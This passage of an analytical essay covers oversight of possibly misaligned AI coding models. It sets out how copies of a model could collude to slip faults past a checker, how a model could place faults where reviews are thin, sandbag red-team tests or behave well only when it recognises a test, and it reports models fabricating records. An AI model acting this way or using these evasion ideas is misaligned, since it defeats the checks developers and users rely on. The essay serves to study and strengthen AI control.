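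The saving disappears if the workers find out which jobs they share, because they can then cheat safely on the rest. But a second worker is still useful if audits are scarce. An employer that can audit only one job in ten has to pay a single worker a large bonus, for a total of 6.1 per job. With two workers who know when they share a job but can't coordinate their answers, it pays 1.6.

If the two workers can also coordinate their answers, the second adds nothing. Suppose the employer gives half its jobs to both workers and wants honesty to pay better than collusion. It has to audit 20% of the jobs done by one worker. It has to audit the same share of the jobs done by both, even when the answers match, because each colluder saves the same effort and risks the same loss as a lone cheat. So the employer audits 20% of all jobs and pays an average of 1.5 rewards per job. It could dismiss the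 second worker, keep the same number of audits and save half a reward per job.

The same argument works if the employer audits the two kinds of job at different rates. Its overall rate lies between the two, so it is at least as high as the lower rate, which was already enough to deter cheating. So for any contract with two colluders, the employer can get the same honesty from one worker for less. Khouzani and colleagues describe the colluders as acting like a single agent.

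### How many audits does a bounty need?

That result applies to an employer who tries to make collusion pay less than honesty. Khouzani and colleagues instead let collusion pay well but make it unstable, so that each colluder would earn even more by breaking the agreement. The employer audits some of the cases where workers' answers differ and pays a bounty to any worker whose answer was right.

The earlier bounty example assumed that the employer redid every disputed job. An employer with few audits can't promise that, and its promise must be believable even if the workers disagree on every job. Suppose an audit now costs 6, the reward is 1 and the employer can afford a bounty of 10. It gives every job to both workers, audits a fifth of the disagreements, and pays both workers as usual for the rest. Two colluders get 1 each. A worker that secretly does the job while the other cheats can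 expect 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 − 1 = 1.8, where the 1 subtracted is the effort of doing the job, so each worker gains by breaking the agreement.

With fewer audits, a worker could still gain by breaking the agreement, but it would also gain by cheating on an honest partner. At an audit rate of one in five, a worker who cheats this way averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, the same as an honest worker earns after costs. Khouzani and colleagues reduce the number of audits needed by changing the payment for unaudited disagreements. If the employer pays each worker 2/3 in those cases, being able to audit one job in seven is enough.

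If this works, the answers always match, so the employer never audits or pays the bounty. The employer pays 2 per job, compared with about 3.86 for a single worker at the same audit capacity. But if it could impose a fine of 9, a single worker would cost only 1.6. The bounty is therefore most useful when audits are expensive and fines are small.

Khouzani and colleagues assume that colluders can't make binding agreements. If they could, they might arrange for one to win the bounty and share it. In the example, a pair that stages a disagreement and gets an audit collects 10, pays a fine of 4 and spends 1 on the work, which leaves 5 to share.

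### Making betrayal profitable

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, consider colluders who can make binding agreements with each other. In their setup, a client gives a computation to two cloud providers and uses smart contracts, which are programs on a public ledger that hold the parties' money and pay it out by fixed rules.

Suppose the client pays each provider 2 for work that costs 1, and takes a deposit of 7 from each. If their answers differ, a trusted arbiter redoes the job for a fee of 5. A provider that gave a wrong answer loses its deposit, which covers the fee, and the honest provider gets the rest as a bonus. The table shows what a provider earns under this "Prisoner's contract".

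| | The other does the work | The other submits the agreed wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work | 1 | 3 |
| Submits the agreed wrong answer | −7 | 2 |

Each provider does better by working, whatever the other does. In general, this requires the deposit to be larger than the cost of the work plus the arbiter's fee. The pair can't profit by staging a disagreement here, because one provider's bonus comes out of the other's deposit, and they would lose 4 between them if they tried.

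The providers can respond with a secret "Colluder's contract" of their own. The ringleader pays the other provider, the follower, a bribe of 0.5. Each also puts down a deposit of 10, which it loses if it breaks the agreement. Now a follower that betrays the ringleader gains 3 from the client but loses 10, so collusion is stable again. If the client offers a bigger bonus, the colluders can increase their deposits, and this could go on forever.

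Dong and colleagues' "Traitor's contract" avoids this contest by rewarding a provider that reports the collusion while appearing to go along with it. This provider, the follower, tells the client about the plan, submits the agreed wrong answer, and separately sends the client the right one. The client calls the arbiter, compensates the follower for its lost deposit, and pays it the usual reward and bonus. The follower also keeps the bribe because it did what it promised the ringleader.

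| Follower's response to the offer | Ringleader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, and both do the work | 1 | 1 |
| Joins and cheats | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Joins but openly submits the right answer | 3 | −7 |
| Joins, cheats and secretly reports it | −7.5 | 3.5 |

A ringleader that expects the follower to report it won't offer to collude. Both providers then do the work, and the client pays 4 without needing the arbiter. To discourage false reports, the client requires a provider that reports collusion to deposit the arbiter's fee, which the provider loses if nobody cheated.

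The contracts work only if the arbiter can tell which answer is right, and the software company's engineers often can't. Dong and colleagues also assume that the providers are separate businesses, each pursuing its own profit. They consider this more realistic than assuming that a single adversary controls both clouds, and they are probably right about cloud companies. But two copies of one misaligned model may be better described as a single adversary.

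### Drawing the same worker twice

Suppose a tenth of the available workers would collude. If the company draws two independently, the chance that both would collude is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. In general, if the share is s and the company draws m workers, the chance that all of them would collude is s^m. But if the workers are identical copies of one model, either all of them would collude or none would, so the chance stays at s.

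| Number of workers | All would collude, independent draws | All would collude, identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% |

For copies, the 10% reflects the company's uncertainty about what kind of model it has, and adding copies doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Belenkiy and colleagues' contractors risked detection because some of the other contractors might be honest. A copy that has decided to cheat has good reason to think the others have too, so comparing the copies' answers may do little to deter it.

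The worst case is that copies behave identically, but they may act differently because they have different instructions, see different files or make different random choices. If each of two copies colludes with probability s, and the correlation between their choices is k, both collude with probability s² + ks(1 − s). With s at 0.1 and k at 0.5, that is 5.5%.

Copies of a model can collude without communicating, because they have the same weights and therefore the same habits from training. But to escape a comparison, they also need to give the same wrong answer. Two copies that each hid a fault in a payroll system would probably write different programs. Two copies asked to check the system could match more easily, since the obvious answer for both is that they found nothing wrong.

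A copy might also reason its way into collusion. Under the Prisoner's contract, a copy that treats the other's choice as fixed will do the work. But a copy might take its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. If it is sure they will match, it cheats, because cheating together is worth 2 and working together is worth 1. If it puts the chance of a match at q, cheating is worth 2q − 7(1 − q) and working is worth q + 3(1 − q), so it cheats when q is more than 10/11, or about 91%. With a deposit of 70, the threshold rises to about 99.3%, but no deposit deters a copy that is certain of a match.

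Philosophers call these two ways of reasoning causal and evidential decision theory, and disagree about which is rational. A company that doesn't know which one its model follows could give the copies different roles and information, so that each has less reason to expect the other to match it.

### When both copies want the same thing

Bounties rely on rivalry between the coding model and the checker. Suppose the coding model hides a fault, and it gains 10 if the fault survives but loses 4 if anyone reports it. The company offers the checker a bounty of 6 for reporting the fault. A checker that cares only about its own payment will report it.

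Now suppose the checker is a copy of the coding model, and both want a certain program to run on as many computers as possible. The bounty is computing power, which they could use to run the program. Keeping quiet advances their shared aim by 10. Reporting the fault advances it by only 2, because the bounty adds 6 and the penalty subtracts 4. The checker therefore keeps quiet, and would do so for any bounty below 14.

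The worker's penalty now counts against reporting, because the checker cares about that loss too. If the bounty is more than 4, the copies also gain by planting faults just to report them.

More generally, let w be the weight that the checker gives to the worker's gains and losses compared with its own payment. It reports the fault if the bounty is more than

w(g + L).

If g is 10 and L is 4, any bounty works when w is 0, but the bounty must exceed 1.4 when w is 0.1 and 14 when w is 1. Dong and colleagues' bonus can't work on a pair with a fully shared aim, because it only moves money from one copy to the other, minus the arbiter's fee. The pair earns 4 by cheating together and 2 by working honestly, but loses 4 if one copy betrays the other.

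Copies of a model don't necessarily share an aim. If a reward-maximising model wants a high score on its own task, it doesn't care about another copy's score, so offering it extra score for reporting other copies should work. A model that wants to keep itself running may or may not count its copies as itself. But if a model wants a lasting outcome in the world, its copies want the same outcome, and rewarding one of them gives it no reason of its own to report the others.

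Secretly planted faults can help even then. Suppose the company pays the checker 50 for each planted fault it flags, and only one in 100 of the faults it sees is genuine. If the checker can't tell them apart, it can let the genuine fault through only by passing the 99 planted ones too. It would then lose 4,950 in payments, far more than the 14 at stake. This works only if the payments are useful for the shared aim and the checker can't recognise its copy's work. A copy may be unusually good at recognising that work, because it can consider how it would have hidden the fault.

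### Different models, similar mistakes

The company could choose a checker from another developer, which might not share the coding model's aims but might still have the same blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% expected by chance). Errors were more similar among models from the same company and among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

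A model judging answers will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer.

Earlier studies had found that models acting as judges favour their own outputs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

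Goel and colleagues found that, across nine judges, a judge's scores rose with its similarity to the model it was judging, even after controlling for accuracy. This is a correlation, and they say that proving the cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. Among the 130 models they compared, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

Large panels of judges are less informative than they look. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

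n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation no panel of any size would be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if they had erred independently. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings.

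The newest models still seem to have this problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on the main test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was only 0.07.

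This suggests that a weaker model can be a better second checker than another leading model. Suppose the first checker misses 20% of hidden faults, and the engineers review everything either checker flags.

| Second checker | Faults it misses | Error correlation | Faults both miss | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 20% | 1 | 20% | 4 L |
| Another leading model | 20% | 0.56 | 13% | 6.7 L |
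| Weaker model | 40% | 0.07 | 9.4% | 9.7 L |
| Equally good, independent model | 20% | 0 | 4% | 24 L |

The weaker model misses twice as many faults as the other leading model but adds more to deterrence, because it misses different ones. It would probably also raise more false alarms, which matters if the engineers have time for only 50 reviews. More independent evidence doesn't guarantee better verdicts, either. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

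These correlations come from ordinary questions, where nobody had tried to hide anything. A worker that could predict which faults most models overlook could choose those, and both checkers would then miss a larger share than in the table.

### Collusion without an agreement

Even workers with separate interests may collude if they expect to meet again. Under the Prisoner's contract, a provider gains 1 by betraying a colluder on a single job. But if the other provider responds by doing honest work from then on, the betrayer earns 1 instead of 2 on every later job. With a discount factor of 0.5 or more, those losses are at least as large as the gain, so the two can keep cheating without any contract or message. A deposit of 17 instead of 7 would raise the gain from betrayal to 11, and collusion would then need a discount factor of at least about 0.92.

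Economists study this kind of collusion in markets, where firms can keep prices high because each fears that a price cut would start a price war. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for two competing firms over many rounds. They told each model to maximise its firm's long-term profit and didn't suggest colluding. The models saw each other's prices but couldn't communicate in any other way. The models quickly arrived at prices well above the competitive level, and GPT-5.2 did the same when the researchers tested it later.

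Small changes to the instructions affected how high the models set prices. To find out why, Fish and colleagues paused some of the games and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that reasoning about price wars was part of the cause. The models also tended to respond to a competitor's low price by setting low prices for several rounds.

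Some but not all differences between the models can weaken this collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar games with versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They prompted a model to be either patient, with a long horizon for its profits, or impatient.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
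| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

A seller with less data can't reliably tell when its rival has undercut it, so its threat to retaliate is weaker. This suggests that the software company should limit what its worker and checker learn about each other's conduct, and avoid pairing the same two repeatedly. Less encouragingly, when the models differed in size, the larger one led on prices and the smaller one followed. A weaker checker may therefore collude with the worker if both gain by it, even if their blind spots differ.

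But high prices don't prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that a cartel requires firms to punish undercutting, and that one can't tell from prices alone whether they would. Models may also charge too much because they misread the market. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. Three of the five markets met the researchers' definition of collusion. In the other two, prices stayed above $1.93, higher than a well-informed cartel would want.

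The same ambiguity arises when two checkers pass a faulty file. Both may have missed the fault, or each may have seen it and expected the other not to report it. The company needs a checker with different blind spots in the first case and different incentives in the second. To investigate, the engineers could have one checker start reporting faults and see whether the other's behaviour changes.

Replacing a colluder or erasing its memory may not end the collusion. *Sticky Collusion* found that when a firm's pricing model was replaced, the new one started near the highest price it was allowed to charge, so prices rose. In a separate auction market in the same paper, sellers with wiped memories read the public record of past trades and kept asking the same price. Prices in most of those auctions weren't far above the competitive level, so this is better evidence that a pricing convention can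 survive a memory wipe than that a cartel can. A software company that starts each review with a fresh copy of its checker may have the same problem if the copy can read the old reviews.

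## What can an adversarial test prove about deployment?

The software company needs to know p, the chance that its checks catch dishonest work, to tell whether they deter cheating. It can't estimate p from past cases, because its engineers can't count the cheating they missed. Planting faults would measure how well the checker finds them, but to test the whole protocol, the company can stage cheating in a red-team/blue-team evaluation.

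The red team, which plays the misaligned model against the blue team's safeguards, can be people or copies of a model told to attack. The red team usually knows how the safeguards work, since a deployed model might find out. Afterwards, someone who knows what the red team did counts how many attempts the safeguards caught. The blue team must also run the safeguards on honest work, because a checker that flagged every file would catch every attack but be useless.

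The red team tries to cheat regardless of what the real model wants, so the test measures only how likely cheating would be to succeed if the model tried. Other tests examine whether a model would try. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. A model that sabotages nothing in such a test may be aligned or may be waiting for a better opportunity, but a company that assumes the worst about the model's motives doesn't have to decide which.

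If the checks block every attempt they catch, a bound on p is enough to limit the company's expected loss. With a p of at least 0.99 and a possible loss of 50 million dollars, each attempt would cost the company at most 500,000 dollars on average. If the company relies on deterrence, it also needs to know what the real model would gain or lose, which the red team can't find out.

### Planning for the worst case

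Suppose the model writes 100 files each week, 80 of application code and 20 build scripts. The engineers can review 20 of the files, and a review exposes 90% of faults. In the past, 95% of honest mistakes were in the application code.

| How the engineers use 20 reviews | Honest mistakes caught | Lowest p for any kind of file |
|---|---|---|
| All on application code | 21% | 0 |
| One file in five of each kind | 18% | 0.18 |

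Reviewing only application code is better on average in ordinary use. But a model that wanted to hide a fault, and knew the policy, would put it in a build script, where it would never be caught. The engineers could instead use what game theorists call minimax reasoning. They work out the worst that an opponent could do against each policy, then choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that means spreading the reviews evenly. If a fault in a build script would gain the model more, they should move reviews to the build scripts until neither kind of file offers it a better opportunity than the other.

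Averages are the right measure for honest mistakes, which don't depend on where the engineers look. Planning for the worst case gives up some protection against those mistakes, which are certain to happen. In this example the loss is only three percentage points, but it could be much larger if the worst case were an exotic attack that the model is unable to carry out.

### Three hundred failed attempts

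Say the red team makes 300 independent attempts and the safeguards catch them all. If each attempt had a chance q of succeeding, all 300 would fail with probability (1 − q)^300. For a q of 1%, that is about 4.9%. A success rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the engineers can rule it out at 95% confidence. In general, n failures without a success give an upper bound on q of

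1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large. Since p is 1 − q, the deterrence condition turns this into the largest gain that the checks would deter.

| Independent attempts, all caught | Upper bound on success | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.9 L |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9.5 L |
| 300 | 1% | 100 L |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 L |

The 95% means that engineers who always set their bound this way would set it too low in at most one test in twenty. It doesn't mean that q has a 95% probability of being below 1%. That probability also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

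If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and if three succeed, it rises to about 2.6%. A success is much easier to interpret than a failure because it proves that a weakness exists, whoever found it.

Attempts are rarely as independent as the formula assumes. A red team might have ten ideas and try each one in 30 slightly different files. If the versions of each idea all work or all fail, the 300 attempts provide only as much evidence as ten independent ones, and the bound is 26%.

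Even when the attempts are independent and the test assumes the worst about the model's motives, the bound applies to the average attempt, whereas a deployed model would pick its best one. Suppose one kind of fault always gets past the checks but makes up only 0.5% of what the red team tries. The red team then has a 22% chance of never trying it in 300 attempts. If that happens, the engineers would report a success rate below 1%, but a model that knew about the weakness would succeed every time.

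A red team can get closer to the worst case by using each failure to improve the next attempt. OpenAI does something similar with auditor agents, models that use a lot of computing power to search for ways another model might misbehave. An auditor adapts the task based on the other model's responses. These audits found, for example, models fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

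A search of this kind is more likely to find the weakest point, but its attempts depend on one another, so the formula no longer applies. A failure that took a long search to find also doesn't show how often the same failure would happen in ordinary work. The company could combine the two approaches by searching for the most promising method and then making 300 fresh attempts with it. The 1% bound would then apply to the best method the red team knows.

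### If the model is better than the red team

The red team may be worse at cheating than the model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists the models Apollo has assessed, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored near-perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, and did better than people. A human red team could therefore be too weak to test the safeguards properly.

However, human testers sometimes have an advantage over models. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR described how one of its researchers, acting in place of a model inside Anthropic, got past the company's monitors with modest effort. METR judged that current models would find this very hard because their planning would also be visible to the monitors.

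The red team's strength matters a lot, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an attacker's odds of success rise tenfold for every 400 points of Elo rating, as in the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied. If the red team succeeds 1% of the time, a model 400 points stronger would succeed about 9% of the time, and one 800 points stronger about 50%. For the model 800 points stronger, the largest gain that the checks deter falls from 99L to about L.

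The company could give the red team extra help, such as more time or more knowledge of the safeguards than the model will have. If the red team still fails, the company has a margin of safety, though it can't say exactly how large. The company could also use the model itself as the red team, which removes the gap in ability. But a misaligned model could sandbag. It might make 300 feeble attempts and leave the company with misplaced confidence in its checks. Rewarding the model in training for successful attacks makes this less likely, because the model would lose reward each time it held back. This training would also teach the model to defeat the company's safeguards, so the company should keep that copy well away from real work.

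All of this requires knowing roughly what the model can do. METR's researchers think this is getting harder to establish, at least for the abilities that matter in AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026).

### Changes after the test

A test result describes the system that the red team attacked. If the company replaces the model a month later, the 300 failures are still evidence about the new one, but weaker evidence than the 1% bound suggests. Suppose the engineers see a 10% chance that the new model would succeed half the time, and otherwise expect its success rate to be 1%. Their overall estimate is then 5.9%, and 5 percentage points of that come from the 10% chance. The largest gain that oversight can deter drops from 99L to about 16L.

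Repairing the safeguards also changes the system, so a test done before the repair can't show that the new safeguards have no weaknesses. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a general way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration.

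Test results may also be going out of date faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If models' ability to get past checks has sped up by the same factor, a company would have to repeat its adversarial tests about twice as often to keep the results equally current.

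### When the model recognises the test

A model's ability to recognise tests hardly matters when people play the attacker, because those people are already trying to cheat, but it does matter when the evidence is the model's own behaviour. Suppose a misaligned model goes through 300 tests without misbehaving, but it recognises 90% of them and always behaves well when it recognises a test. Only the other 30 tests are informative, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is 9.5% instead of 1%. If it recognises all 300, the engineers learn nothing about what it does unobserved.

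Evaluators usually don't know how many tests the model recognised. Souly and colleagues examined how well models can tell tests from real use and how inclined they are to do so. Separating the two is useful because a model that can recognise a test may not mention, or even consider, whether it is being tested.

Developers try to make tests more realistic. OpenAI takes conversations from real use, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. When a task involves software tools, another model simulates their responses. These methods remove some clues that the model is being tested but add others, since a simulated tool may contradict itself. OpenAI warns that the next generation of models may easily recognize a setting as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous one.

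Overseers can benefit, though, when a model can't reliably tell tests from real work. Suppose the model thinks any opportunity to cheat has an even chance of being a test, in which cheating would gain it nothing and the engineers would certainly notice. If p in real work is 0.18, the model puts its chance of getting caught at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18, or 0.59. The checks then deter cheating for gains of up to 1.44L instead of 0.22L. Realistic tests can deter cheating for the same reason that planted faults keep a checker reading. The effect lasts only while the model remains unsure, and a model that acts from habit may not be deterred at all.

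Even if the model doesn't recognise a test, the results can be a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment if the real work is different. The red team might hide faults in 50-line functions, while the deployed model spends weeks on a whole payroll system with access to customer records. OpenAI similarly says that its internal monitoring reflects how its researchers work and may not generalise to other settings. The company deploying the model could run red-team exercises in the live system with harmless faults, or restrict the model to the kinds of task that the red team covered.

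### Safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to explain why a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk when they develop or deploy it, including inside the company.

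The software company might argue that its model is safe enough to write payroll code for the next six months. Its case could have these parts.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The engineers know which acts could do serious harm | A study of everything the model can reach |
| Attempts at those acts succeed less than 1% of the time | The red team's 300 failed attempts |
| The model is no better at them than the red team | Tests of the model's abilities |
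| The system and its tasks match those in the test | Records of changes and limits on use |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Estimates of the damage, and of the model's g and L if the case relies on deterrence |

Of the five claims, the adversarial test supports only the one about the success rate. If the engineers are 90% sure of each claim, and the claims are independent, they should be only 59% sure that all five are true. If any claim is false, the argument fails, though disaster doesn't necessarily follow. Listing the claims separately also shows where more work would help. If the engineers doubt that they have thought of every harmful act, another 3,000 attempts at the acts they did think of won't help much.

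A developer can sometimes make a simpler case, based on what the model is unable to do. Apollo concluded in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through covert misconduct. If that is right, the quality of the checks matters much less. But this argument weakens as models become more capable, and assessors may not always be ready to draw a conclusion. Two months after the GPT-5.2 assessment, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

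*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) is an early example of a structured risk argument. It concludes that there is a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its misalignment argument is the most formal of the three, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. OpenAI plans to make its adversarial audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

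A developer that writes its own safety case has a reason to favour evidence that supports deployment. Anthropic released its 2025 report with an internal review and an external review by METR. METR wrote the assessment in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) itself. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and explained how they monitored those models. The developers also decided which of this private information METR could publish.

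### Commitments to outside assessors

In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for assessors' work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment.

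Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving such access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, but they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly. Other evaluators start with less access, and those at the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's approval to publish.

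OpenAI signed its agreements with four assessors a month later and described them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the longer quotations in TheZvi's post and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
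| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a further study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

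These subjects match several weak points in a safety case. Transluce examines the tests themselves, and METR will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. But OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. TheZvi objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

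Critics also say that assessors have much less access than employees do. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, cites Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She said that assessors can't see OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

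Time is another limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

Developers choose their assessors, so an assessor that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. If the developer also controls publication, readers can't tell whether a favourable report was edited to look that way unless they know whether anything was removed. Apollo's terms with OpenAI partly address this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

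Four outside assessments that appeared in October and November came from earlier engagements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. According to TheZvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR doubted the risk report's methodology but agreed that the risk is low.

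METR had much more access for two assessments it published on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

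Only one of the four, a pilot study at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, tried to defeat a developer's safeguards. The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the researchers weren't allowed to say whether OpenAI had redacted anything. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in use, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes. They had assessed the monitoring as it stood on 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.
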